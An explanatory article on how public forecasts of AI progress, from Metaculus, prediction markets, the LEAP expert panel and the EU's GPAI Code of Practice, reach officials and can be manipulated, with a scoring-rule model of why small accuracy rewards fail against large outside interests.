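# Manipulation of public AI forecasts that inform policy decisions

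## How public forecasts of AI progress are made

A public forecast of AI progress is a published probability or date for some development in artificial intelligence, such as a system reaching a certain level of ability by 2030 or causing a disaster. Most of these numbers come from prediction markets, forecasting websites and surveys of experts. Journalists quote them, and funders and officials consult them when they decide what to pay for or regulate. Someone manipulates a forecast when they act to change it because they want to influence people who read it or whose money depends on it, and not because they believe the new number. The practice is older than AI. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes politicians betting on their own victory in the hope of making it look more likely.

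One of the most cited forecasts in the field is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though each forecasting question defines it differently. The forecast comes from Metaculus, a website where volunteers make predictions. In response to its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), forecasters predict the date on which somebody will announce such a system. In early December 2026, the median prediction from about 1,900 forecasters was 15 April 2030, which means the combined forecast gave even odds of an announcement before that day.

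The spread around the date is wide. In October 2026, Metaculus showed a median of 8 November 2030, with the middle half of the probability running from March 2028 to October 2036. The median has also shifted by years. It stood at April 2030 in February 2025, at February 2033 in June 2026, and at April 2030 again in December 2026. Forecasters had plenty of AI news to react to, so these shifts are not evidence of manipulation, but they make it impossible to spot a deliberate push of a few months by looking at the chart.

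### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if a stated event happens. Suppose a share pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing otherwise, and trades at 40 cents. Someone who puts the chance at 60% expects 60 cents back on each share, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Someone who puts the chance at 20% bets the other way. Readers take the resulting price as a probability, here 40%, but this is an approximation. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) notes that the theoretical results tying price to average belief assume traders who are well informed, risk-averse and limited in how much they can stake.

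Every buyer needs a seller, and a question that few people trade may not have one. A market maker, which can be a trader or a formula, solves this by always offering to buy and sell. Its offers therefore determine how far each trade moves the price.

On Manifold, which hosts more markets than any other platform, people mostly trade in a play currency called mana. Rasooly and Rozzi, who ran an experiment there, put its active users at around 10,000 at the time and report that users could donate winnings to charity and climb leaderboards. They found the prices well calibrated, meaning that events priced at 70% happened about 70% of the time. Play money can therefore produce good forecasts, but this finding doesn't show whether those forecasts can withstand deliberate manipulation.

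Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket bet large amounts of real money. They moved about $7 billion through Polymarket in 2024. Smart and colleagues report that Kalshi's notional volume passed $20 billion in December 2025 and that the company had announced it could handle single trades of up to $100 million. PredictIt, an older platform, limited each trader's position to $3,500 per market. Much of the published evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from platforms with similarly small caps.

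Readers can infer little about a single market from the size of its platform. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the Metaculus AGI question and its criteria, had attracted 23 traders and about 12,000 mana of trading by April 2026. Its expected date was in 2036. This market is thin, meaning that it has so little money or so few traders that a small trade moves the price.

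Traders can profit when a question resolves, meaning that its outcome is officially decided, or earlier by selling to someone who will pay more than they did. If a question may stay open for decades, they are more likely to profit from selling early. That profit depends on what other people come to believe, whether or not those beliefs are right.

### Community forecasts

A community forecast combines the predictions of a site's users without betting. Anyone can sign up to Metaculus and enter a probability or, for a question about timing, a probability distribution over dates. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, the site takes the median of users' latest predictions, giving newer ones more weight. The result is an aggregate, which is any single number that combines many forecasts, such as a price, median or mean.

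Metaculus users stake nothing on their forecasts. *Less Noise, More Truth*, published by Metaculus, attributes their motivation to leaderboards, medals, cash tournaments and, above all, the wish to be right and to contribute something useful. Metaculus cites a good record, including a finish in the 99.5th percentile of a large forecasting contest in 2023. That record covers only questions that have resolved, and the AGI question has not.

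Forecasters earn points for accuracy under a scoring rule, a formula that rewards or penalises a forecast once the outcome is known. Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability a user gave to the actual outcome, and rescales them so that a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question earns zero. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a forecaster who thinks an event is 80% likely. If she enters 80%, she gains 68 points if it happens and loses 132 if it doesn't, for an expected gain of 28. If she exaggerates to 90%, she gains 85 or loses 232, and her expected gain falls to 21. Forecasters call such a rule "proper" because nobody can raise their expected score by entering a probability they don't believe.

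Proper scoring gives forecasters an incentive to report what they believe, but that incentive is tiny for the AGI question because the question is scheduled to close on 24 December 2199. Metaculus averages a user's score over the whole period from opening to scheduled closing, and if the event comes early, it counts the remaining time as zeros. Without this rule, users could gain by betting on early outcomes first and switching later. If a company announced a qualifying system in April 2030, the question would have run for under ten of its 179 years. The highest possible Baseline score, which measures a forecast against chance, is 183 on a question of this type. A forecaster who held that score from the first day would end up with about 10 points, and one who held it from December 2026 would end up with between 3 and 4.

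Forecasters on the AGI question must wait even longer for medals. Under Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, a question counts towards the accuracy medals for the shortest period that contains its scheduled closing date, even if it closes early. The AGI question's period cannot end before 31 December 2199.

Metaculus awards cash through tournaments, which divide their prize pool when they end, so the AGI question, with a closing date in 2199, does not fit. The sums are also modest. *The Metaculus Cup Series Is Live* announced a pool of $5,000. The date a user enters on the AGI question therefore has almost no effect on the rewards she receives in her lifetime. By default, the site withdraws a forecast if its author has not renewed it after a tenth of the question's lifetime, which here is almost 18 years, although old forecasts lose influence long before then because newer ones get more weight.

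### Expert panels

An expert panel is a chosen group of people who answer forecasting questions once or repeatedly. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025, answers questions about AI roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts answered at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. LEAP also surveys 60 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the American public.

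Experts receive $166.67 for each monthly survey, superforecasters $83.33 and members of the public $8. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey. These fees don't depend on accuracy, but the institute awards separate prizes for accuracy under proper scoring rules after questions resolve. Many of the questions concern 2030 or 2040. Where no good data will exist, the organisers plan to ask the panel on the resolution date for its best estimate of the true value, and they are exploring methods that score a respondent against the answers of other respondents. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that a large prize for the top few can tempt people to report more extreme forecasts than they believe.

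The panel depends on outside money. Support from the foundation Open Philanthropy was $1,071,000 over two years, as part of the foundation's work on risks from advanced AI, according to the grant notice *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*.

In spring 2026 the organisers asked the panel about AGI, among other things, and published the answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median forecast for AGI was 2050, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026). AGI here meant a system that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost.

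Forecasting programs are becoming an alternative to all of these. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on conventional questions. He contrasts them with hired teams of superforecasters, which cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. He considers it unsettled how well the programs do on less conventional questions. Metaculus excludes bots from the community forecast by default, so human volunteers still supply the AGI date that people quote.

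### Small rewards, large decisions

Forecasters compete for points, play money or a few hundred dollars, but their readers may use the forecasts to draft a law or divide a budget. Murphy and colleagues cite a figure of $130 billion for private investment in AI worldwide in 2024. Forecasts influence only an unknown part of such sums, but even a very small part would exceed every reward described above except the winnings on large real-money markets.

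The incentive that matters for manipulation is a forecaster's outside interest, meaning what they gain or lose from others believing the forecast, apart from any reward for accuracy. A researcher at an AI company may own shares that rise when AGI seems close. A campaigner for regulation may want legislators to believe that time is short, and a campaigner against it may want the opposite. Panels can't easily avoid such people, because experts tend to have outside interests. LEAP's organisers recruited the experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult, and 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Their employment is not evidence that any of them skewed their answers.

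### What counts as manipulation

The definition turns on belief and purpose, so a forecast can be badly wrong, or lopsided, without anyone having manipulated it.

Forecasters often make honest mistakes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies, who have about the strongest outside interest, were only a little too optimistic. An outside interest is a reason to check a forecast but does not show that it is false.

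Forecasts can also be distorted when everybody answers sincerely but the mix of respondents is unrepresentative. In LEAP, 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of leading AI labs made up 8% of respondents, compared with 18% of those invited. The organisers reweighted the answers to match the invitation list and saw no meaningful change in the results. This is reassuring about these particular imbalances, but the reweighting could not correct any bias in how the invitation list was chosen.

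Trading on inside knowledge usually makes a market's forecast more accurate. An employee who knows that a model will be released next month, and buys shares accordingly, moves the price towards the truth. She may break the law or her employer's rules, and she takes money from other traders, but she becomes a manipulator if she trades against what she knows in order to mislead. Several LEAP panelists skip questions on which they have inside information.

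Forecasters may also misreport their probabilities to improve their chances of winning a tournament. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, pointed out that tournaments which pay only the top few places reward this, since a bold guess is more likely to finish first. Forecasters who do this report numbers they don't believe, but they aren't trying to manipulate readers. In March 2024, Metaculus changed its tournament formula to one that it calls essentially proper when there are enough independent questions.

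A user may move her AGI date from 2035 to 2030 because she read something persuasive or because she wants to create a headline. The site records the same entry in both cases, so outsiders may not be able to tell which reason she had.

### Four places where a forecast can be moved

Between the forecaster and the decision there are four points at which somebody can change the number that a reader ends up with:

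1. The individual report. A forecaster enters a date or probability that she does not believe.
2. The price or aggregate. A trader buys enough shares to shift a price, or a group of users coordinate their entries to shift a median. Later traders may push a price back, and the share of the original push that they undo is the reversion.
3. The question and its resolution. Whoever words a question decides what counts as AGI, and whoever resolves it decides whether the event has happened. On Metaculus any user can propose a question, moderators select and edit, and only administrators resolve.
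4. The citation. A writer chooses which forecast to quote and how to describe it.

Selective citation requires no tampering with any forecast. In June 2026, a writer could have cited a real source for the claim that forecasters expected AGI in 2028 (Metaculus's median for a "weakly general" system), 2033 (its median for the stricter AGI question) or 2050 (from LEAP).

People also miscite forecasts by accident. One LEAP question asked respondents to predict what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The answers are predictions about the panel's opinions, but they are easy to mistake for probabilities of rapid progress. The blogger titotal argued in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that respondents had probably misread the question. The LEAP team then changed its wording to match the question it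 had asked, but maintained that the main findings stood.

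## How AI forecasts reach officials, funders and the press

The danger of manipulation depends on how readers use a forecast, because nobody gains much by changing one that readers ignore. In the weakest case, somebody quotes the forecast in a speech, an article or a hearing. Officials go further when they use a forecast as evidence in a government document, and further still when they make a rule that requires somebody to produce or consult one. A forecast has the most influence when a decision would have gone differently without it.

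In most documented cases, officials, funders or journalists quote a forecast or use it as evidence, though the European Union has written forecasting into a rule. Proof that a forecast changed a decision is rare, partly because decision-makers seldom publish their reasons in enough detail. Officials sometimes get their predicted dates directly from AI companies rather than from community forecasts, market prices or expert panels.

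### Dates quoted to Congress

On 25 June 2025, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. In the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), nobody cites a community forecast, a prediction market or an expert panel. The members got their forecast dates from a witness, Jack Clark, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic and runs its policy work.

Clark was forecasting "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre. His wording became more definite over the 100-minute hearing. In his opening statement he said he believed such AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". Answering a question about state laws, he said extremely powerful systems were "going to be built in the coming 18 months or so". Near the end he told another member that "powerful AI arrives at the end of 2026 or early 2027". He never gave a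 probability, and no member asked how he had worked out the forecast.

Members still connected the date to decisions. Congress was debating a moratorium on state regulation of AI, and Clark told Representative Seth Moulton that he could hardly emphasise enough how short the timeline was, and that states should keep the option to act if Congress passed no federal law. Moulton replied that he hoped this would inform his colleagues' votes on a bill due that week. Representative Ro Khanna asked when the government would need agreed safety tests. Clark worked back from his date and said they should ideally be ready within a year.

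Six days later the Senate struck the moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to 1. Senators had many objections to the moratorium, and nothing in the hearing shows that quoting Clark's date changed any votes.

Anthropic has an outside interest in what Congress believes about when powerful AI will arrive. Clark asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China, more government use of AI and 50 gigawatts of new power capacity for the industry by 2027, all of which seem more urgent if powerful AI is close. He also asked for more government testing of AI models, which would place some burden on his company. These requests don't show that he doubted his date. But a company that can testify before Congress can influence lawmakers directly, without needing to move a market price or a community median.

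Another witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, told members about a "San Francisco consensus" that very advanced systems may arrive sooner than anyone is prepared for. Beall gave no number and did not say who agreed or what question they had answered, although the phrase sounds like an aggregate forecast. The third witness, the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken, thought it difficult or impossible to predict how the competition over AI would develop.

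The period Clark gave for his forecast has begun, but people can still argue over whether he was right because there is no agreed test for "a country of geniuses in a data centre".

### Forecasts as evidence in British government papers

The UK's Government Office for Science advises ministers and civil servants on scientific evidence. In 2023 its staff wrote a paper on the future of advanced AI, now published as *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2025). They reported that in surveys from 2011 to 2022, estimates of when human-level AI would be 50% likely ranged from 2040 to 2068, and that forecasts in some public surveys and on some prediction platforms put AGI "much sooner".

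The only platform forecast listed in the footnote is Metaculus's question about the first "weakly general" AI system. To count, a single system must hold a conversation well enough to pass for human, resolve ambiguous sentences, score well on the maths section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam) and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Forecasters found these tests demanding when the question opened in 2020, but a system could pass all four and still fall far short of people at most cognitive work. The officials were therefore comparing survey dates for human-level AI with a platform's date for something easier, which explains some of the gap between "2040 to 2068" and "much sooner".

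They also left out the date that Metaculus showed and the range around it. The survey range shows how far the surveys' midpoints differed, but readers could mistake it for the period in which human-level AI would probably arrive. In the survey with the 2068 midpoint, for instance, half the probability lay after 2068.

The forecast apparently had little effect on the paper's conclusions. The officials called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" that often overestimates or underestimates technological progress. They suggested that focusing on AGI might not be productive, and built five scenarios for 2030 around capabilities, safety, access, use and geopolitics. They also said the paper was not a statement of government policy. A manipulator who shifted the Metaculus date by a year in October 2023 would probably not have changed the paper's wording, because "much sooner" would still have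 been true.

The Government Office for Science updated its AI scenarios in June 2026. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) assigns no probabilities to them, and its reference list includes no forecasting site, prediction market or forecasting panel. Officials relied heavily on measured trends instead. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that the length of software task that leading models could complete about half the time had grown from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Another trend, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, implied that the leading computing clusters of 2028 could be up to 20 times as powerful as those of 2026.

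Nobody can change figures like METR's by opening accounts on a forecasting site. The figures can still mislead when people apply them too broadly, and the officials warned that METR's measure covers software work at partial reliability and does not show that systems are equally autonomous in other work. The officials also made some forecasts in words, writing, for example, that systems close to human level were likely to emerge in certain strategic domains within a few years.

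The health department's use of the scenarios is the best-documented case of influence in the British papers. Its officials wanted to test their strategies against different futures. They treated high AI capability as a baseline assumption, so they chose the three scenarios that assume advanced AI and left out the two in which progress slows. This was reasonable, because they wanted to know how the health system would deploy and govern advanced AI, not whether it would exist. Even so, the department had taken scenarios published without probabilities and made continued progress a working assumption.

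The department used the exercise to look for weak points in its strategies and for actions that would hold up in several futures, which goes beyond quoting a forecast. But the published case study doesn't mention any policy that changed as a result, and the assumption of high AI capability did not come from a public aggregate forecast that an outsider could have manipulated.

### A funder's stated reasons

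Funders sometimes publish the estimates behind their priorities. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), explained why the foundation would make risks from advanced AI a major priority. Part of his case was that he saw at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years. By this he meant systems that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

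This case comes closer than any of the government cases to showing that a forecast changed a decision, because the person who made the decision cited the forecast as a reason. It does not prove it, since Karnofsky had other reasons, including the small amount of money then going to the problem, and might have made the same choice if the estimate had been 5%. The estimate was also the foundation's own judgement, so nobody could have altered it by trading in a market or entering dates on a website. A public forecast could have influenced it only by persuading Karnofsky or his advisers.

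Open Philanthropy's later support for the LEAP expert panel does not show that the panel's answers have directed any grants.

### Forecasting in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU has gone further and asked AI companies to forecast their own progress. Its AI Act places obligations on companies that provide general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. In July 2025 the EU published the GPAI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can sign and follow to show that they comply. The European Commission offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and focuses its enforcement on whether they keep to the Code, so a company that signs and then ignores a commitment risks scrutiny.

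The Code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Companies must consider "systemic" risks, such as a model that helps people build biological weapons or escapes human control, and divide each into tiers of severity, which they define themselves, mainly by what a model can do. Measure 1.1(2)(c) calls for each company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The company can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It may also consider aggregate forecasts, surveys and other estimates produced with other providers.

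Suppose a company's best model is in the second of four tiers for cyberattacks. The company must estimate when it will have a model in the third. An estimate of 2027 has no automatic consequences, because the Code requires extra precautions only once a model reaches the tier. The estimate can still influence what the regulator asks about, and how soon.

The rule requires forecasts but does not require anyone to consult a public one. A company could cite Metaculus or LEAP in its explanation or ignore both.

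On 27 March 2026, a taskforce of signatories discussed going further, with companies submitting forecasts twice a year and readers seeing pooled, anonymous results. According to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*, the pooled forecasts would cover trends in areas such as computing capacity, algorithmic efficiency and data availability. The Commission hoped they would show how capabilities might develop across the industry.

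The idea is appealing because a company's employees have a view of its next training run that volunteers on a forecasting site lack. The Government Office for Science made a similar point in 2023, when it noted that developers may be more certain than outsiders about what their next models will do and when. Todd's comparison also showed that company leaders' public predictions have been fairly accurate in the recent past.

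### What the AI Office did next

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models, appears not to have announced any decision on the pooled forecasts. The taskforce met again on 17 July 2026. *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, by the civil-society project CADE, describes a discussion of how companies can learn from the way people use released models, when they may relax precautions because of a competitor, and how they should respect copyright. The meeting ended with an overview of current initiatives under the Code, but CADE does not say whether the forecasts were among them.

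Later in the year the AI Office turned to other evidence. On 16 November the Office gave the AI Act's Advisory Forum a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A week later it met the Act's panel of independent scientists. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists their planned work: evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and loss of control. It does not mention pooled forecasts. As of early December 2026, the twice-yearly scheme is best described as an idea that signatories discussed.

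The AI Office could take this up by issuing guidance on concepts in the Code or by organising a formal update, both of which it can do according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. It must review the Code at least every two years, so a review is due by the summer of 2027. Signatories could choose whether to sign an updated text, and any of them can withdraw from the Code at any time, so a company that disliked compulsory forecasts would have some bargaining power.

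The office's role has changed since March. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to enforce the GPAI obligations, and on 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. If the scheme went ahead now, companies would be sending forecasts to an office that can also investigate them.

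### Why a company might shade its date

A regulated company has reasons to report that its models will reach a new danger tier later than it believes they will. If it says its next model may get there within six months, the AI Office can reasonably ask whether the matching precautions are ready. A date three years away would give the office less reason to ask. An honest early forecast might also reveal a release schedule to competitors, or be used after an accident as evidence that the company foresaw the danger.

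Companies also have other reasons to forecast an early date. Investors pay for the prospect of powerful models, and the Government Office for Science judged in 2023 that such incentives were very likely to influence "the public and private statements from industry figures". Confidential forecasts would therefore not necessarily escape the pressure. A company may also want governments to feel urgency about electricity or export controls, as Clark did in Washington. Predicting danger too early is also safer for a company's reputation than predicting it too late, because it looks cautious rather than negligent.

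The taskforce's July agenda suggests another motive. Some companies' safety policies contain "marginal-risk" clauses that let them go ahead with more capable models if a competitor has already deployed a potentially unsafe system. According to CADE, the AI Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. A pooled forecast that the whole industry was about to cross a danger threshold would not satisfy such a clause by itself, but it could make a company's argument about competitors sound more plausible.

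These motives push forecasts in opposite directions, so nobody can correct the reports by adding or subtracting a fixed number of months. A company may predict dates that are too early when it is raising money and too late when it is under investigation. It would also face little penalty for error unless the AI Office scored its forecasts afterwards. This is reasoning from incentives, as no published case shows a signatory misreporting under Measure 1.1(2)(c).

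### What anonymity protects and hides

Companies would probably be more candid if competitors and investors could not trace a forecast to its author. A firm could then predict a delay without hurting its share price, or a breakthrough without telling rivals that it expected one. Pooling forecasts also helps regulators because honest errors in different directions partly cancel out.

If the AI Office collects the individual answers and publishes only the pooled result, companies are anonymous to the public but not to the office, which regulates them, so they still have a motive to report late. If an independent body collects the answers and gives the office only the pooled result, companies can be more candid, but the office can't ask any of them to explain a strange answer. Signatories already give the office their safety frameworks, which contain the dates required by Measure 1.1(2)(c),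 so it could compare those dates with the answers if it knew which company gave each answer.

Anonymity would prevent outsiders from comparing what a company tells its regulator with what it tells investors, and from tracking which companies forecast well. They also could not tell whether a change in the pooled date came from new evidence across companies or from one firm whose interests had changed.

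Confidentiality would also be fragile, because few companies build models at this level. Suppose six firms report how many months away they expect a milestone to be, and the published average is 24. In the next round one firm drops out, the other five repeat their answers, and the average falls to 22. The total has dropped from 144 months to 110, so anyone can work out that the missing firm said 34. Publishing a median would make this harder, although with so few answers a median can depend heavily on one firm near the middle.

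Pooled tier forecasts would be hard to interpret because each company defines its own tiers and forecasts the next one above its own best model. One company might forecast when a system will give useful help to amateur hackers, while another forecasts when a system will be able to attack a power grid unaided. The average of those two dates would not be a forecast of either event. Trends such as computing capacity are easier to pool because companies can use the same units.

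The Code's permission to use aggregate forecasts could also create a feedback loop. Companies could consult the pooled forecast when preparing their own estimates, which would then go into the next pool. If one large firm reported a late date, the pooled date would move later, and other firms could cite it in good faith to justify moving theirs. After a few rounds, the companies might seem to agree independently when they had mostly relied on each other's estimates.

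### How a forecast changes as people cite it

Most readers know a forecast only through a sentence written by an official or journalist, which leaves out details of the original question. The British officials in 2023 dropped the word "weakly" and the date. Clark first said "could be buildable" but was more definite in his later answers. A writer who quotes Metaculus's AGI date as a single year omits the wide range around it.

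A dispute about the LEAP panel shows how hard it is to decide when a summary is wrong. On 23 February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published a report on the panel's fifth survey and a shorter blog post. One question concerned ForecastBench, a test that compares the accuracy of AI systems with the accuracy a group of superforecasters achieved in 2024. The median superforecaster expected AI to exceed the group's 2024 accuracy by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

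In the blog post, the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group on automated forecasting progress". Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to "bullish" in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. It pointed to a passage in the full report, but not in the post, where the institute explained that respondents disagreed about what the milestone would mean. Many thought AI did well on questions with plenty of data, such as weather and sport, but struggled with geopolitics. Others said that a fixed human score from 2024, combined with repeated attempts by many AI systems, could "overstate genuine forecasting superiority".

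Good Judgment's objection to the word "bullish" has some merit. A superforecaster might predict an early win because she expects rapid progress or because she thinks the test is too easy to win by luck, and "bullish" describes only the first reason. But the institute acknowledged the disagreement in the same passage of its blog post, which says that the significance of the achievement "is debated". The passage leaves out the reasons for the doubts, as summaries usually do. Good Judgment exaggerated when it called the full report "a very different story".

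Good Judgment has a commercial interest of its own, since AI systems that match its forecasters threaten its business, and it chose a favourable way to present its forecasters' lead. It wrote that superforecasters were "almost 50% more accurate" than the nearest AI system on questions taken from prediction markets, with scores of 0.40 and 0.59, where lower is better. The AI system's score was 48% higher than the superforecasters', but Good Judgment could have described the same gap by saying that the superforecasters' score was 32% lower.

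The two organisations clashed again a few months later. In July 2026, the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It had also announced on social media that several models were now "statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters". Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* called this "clickbait" and complained that the institute had placed its caveats where casual readers would miss them.

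The phrase is easy to misread, because it means only that a statistical test found no clear difference. That can happen when two groups are equally good or when there are too few data to separate them. For the system from Cassi AI, the test gave a p-value of 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the direction tested, about 41% of the time. The institute wrote in its article that the results fitted parity better than AI superiority and might change as more questions resolved. It also planned a new round with human superforecasters for the autumn. More people will have seen the social media post than the article and its caveats.

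Even with those caveats, AI systems had matched the human benchmark by mid-2026. The superforecasters' 2028 date for AI to beat it, which Good Judgment thought the institute had oversold in February, now looks more likely to be too late than too early.

Neither organisation's wording is evidence of manipulation. Careless citation can misrepresent rules about forecasting as well as forecasts themselves. Digital Watch, reporting on the EU taskforce's March meeting, described the estimates of when companies will pass their highest risk tier as "a central proposal", but the estimates had been part of the Code since July 2025. A reader relying on that account would have thought the EU was still considering a commitment that companies had already signed.

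## Why small rewards for accuracy fail against large outside interests

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who cares only about her score does best by reporting what she believes. If she also gains from what readers believe, she does best by reporting a different number. The size of the difference depends on how large her outside interest is relative to the reward for accuracy.

### One forecaster with something to gain

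Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports r. A quadratic scoring rule, also known as a Brier score, penalises her by the squared distance between her report and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the rule has size c, in dollars, she loses c(1 − r)² if the event happens and cr² if it doesn't. Her expected loss is

c[p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²] = c(r − p)² + cp(1 − p).

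The last term reflects the uncertainty of the event itself, and she can't change it. The term c(r − p)² is what she loses by misreporting, and it is zero when she reports her belief.

Now suppose each unit of reported probability is worth v dollars to her, so that raising her report from 0 to 100% would gain her v. She wants to maximise vr − c(r − p)². Raising r slightly brings in v per unit and costs 2c(r − p) per unit, so she stops where the two are equal:

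r = p + v/(2c).

With c = $10 and v = $2, the shift is 2/20, or 10 percentage points. If she believes the probability is 40%, she reports 50%. The higher number is worth 20 cents to her and costs her 10 cents in expected score.

Small lies cost her almost nothing under this rule. A one-point exaggeration costs her a tenth of a cent and earns her two cents. Raising c shrinks the distortion but never removes it, and limiting it to one point requires c to be fifty times v.

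A large enough outside interest pushes her report to one end of the scale. If she believes the probability is 40% and v is $12 or more, she reports 100%. If she would gain $8 or more from a low number, she reports 0%. The logarithmic scores that Metaculus uses penalize a confident miss far more heavily, so under them she would stop short of both ends but still exaggerate.

Readers rarely know v. If they knew both v and c, they could undo a moderate distortion by subtracting v/(2c) from the forecaster's report. This doesn't work for a report of 100%, because a forecaster with v = $12 will report 100% whether she believes the probability is 40% or 90%.

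For someone with a financial stake, v can easily be much larger than c. Suppose an investor holds $1 million in AI shares that would rise by 1% if the published probability of some breakthrough went from 0 to 100%. Her v is $10,000, and a scoring rule would need a c of $500,000 to keep her forecast within one percentage point of her belief.

The formula leaves out conscience. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) cites evidence that people strongly prefer to be honest and to look honest. In the $2 example, the best lie gains the forecaster only 10 cents, and most people would probably not bother. Honesty protects the forecast less when she stands to gain thousands of dollars or thinks a false number would serve a good cause.

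### A share in an average

In a mean of N forecasts, each person's report counts for 1/N. If the published mean is worth v to a forecaster, her best report is therefore p + v/(2cN). With c = $10 and v = $2, she shifts her report by ten percentage points if she is the only forecaster, but by a tenth of a point if there are 100.

This holds even if all 100 have the same interest. Each ignores how her exaggeration benefits the other 99, so each exaggerates by a tenth of a point, and the mean shifts by the same amount.

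If all 100 agree to act together, each takes into account the benefit to the whole group, which is 100 times as large as their own. This cancels the 1/N, and each shifts by the full ten points. If only ten of them coordinate, each shifts by one point, ten times as far as they would alone. A large crowd therefore protects well against people acting separately, but much less well against a company, campaign or online community that can organise its members.

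### Why the reward shrinks for questions about AI

In the formula, c is what the reward is worth to the forecaster when she makes her report. For many AI questions, that is far less than the reward's face value.

Delay is the simplest reason. If the forecaster discounts the future at 5% a year, a $10 reward paid in 20 years is worth $3.77 today, and an outside interest of $2 shifts her report by 27 points instead of 10. She usually gets the outside benefit as soon as people read the forecast.

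Hoga and Lehmann show that delay can also bias a forecaster who has no outside interest. When an event can happen at any time before a deadline, a forecaster who predicted it is rewarded as soon as it happens, but one who predicted that it wouldn't happen must wait until the deadline. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance of the event this year and a 30% chance next year, and values a reward this year at one and a half times a reward next year. She believes the total probability is 50%, but she does best by reporting about 55%.

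The researchers looked for this pattern among 202 active Metaculus forecasters. On questions with a fixed date, such as elections, the forecasts were close to calibrated. On questions where the event could come early, forecasters gave an average probability of about 79% to events that happened 70% of the time. The gap persisted when the researchers compared each forecaster's answers across the two types of question and adjusted for topic.

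Impatience may not be the whole explanation. Half the forecasts had horizons of less than 118 days. For impatience alone to turn 70% into 79%, forecasters would have to value the rewards for a "yes" about 1.6 times as highly as those for a "no", which is a large difference for a wait of a few months. Hoga and Lehmann point out that forecasts were too low when a question asked whether something would *not* happen, which counts against a habit of saying yes too often. But a habit of expecting too much change would produce the same result. Either way, the bias is not manipulation. It also doesn't always make AI forecasts too early, since Todd found that forecasters underestimated recent AI progress.

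Their preferred remedy is to ask whether the event will have happened by a fixed date and to pay everyone on that date. This removes the advantage of early outcomes, but everyone has to wait for the reward, so its present value stays low.

Some questions may never resolve, because the site closes or the administrators cancel a question whose wording fits nothing that happened. If the forecaster sees only a one-in-four chance of being scored, a $10 rule is worth $2.50 to her, and the same $2 interest shifts her report by 40 points.

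The problem is worse for questions about catastrophe, because nobody can collect a reward after human extinction. The forecaster expects to be scored only if the catastrophe doesn't happen, in which case a forecast of 0% scores best. She therefore reports 0% whatever she believes, unless she has an outside interest, which makes her best report v/(2c(1 − p)). For v = $2 and c = $10, she reports 10.1% if she believes the risk is 1% and 11.1% if she believes it is 10%, so her report almost entirely reflects her outside interest.

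### Rewarding agreement with another panel

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to pay forecasters without waiting for the outcome. An organiser recruits people with strong records, divides them into separate groups and rewards each person for coming close to the other group's median. The organiser can pay within days, even on a question about extinction. The Astral Codex Ten post *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everybody expects the others to aim for the truth, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

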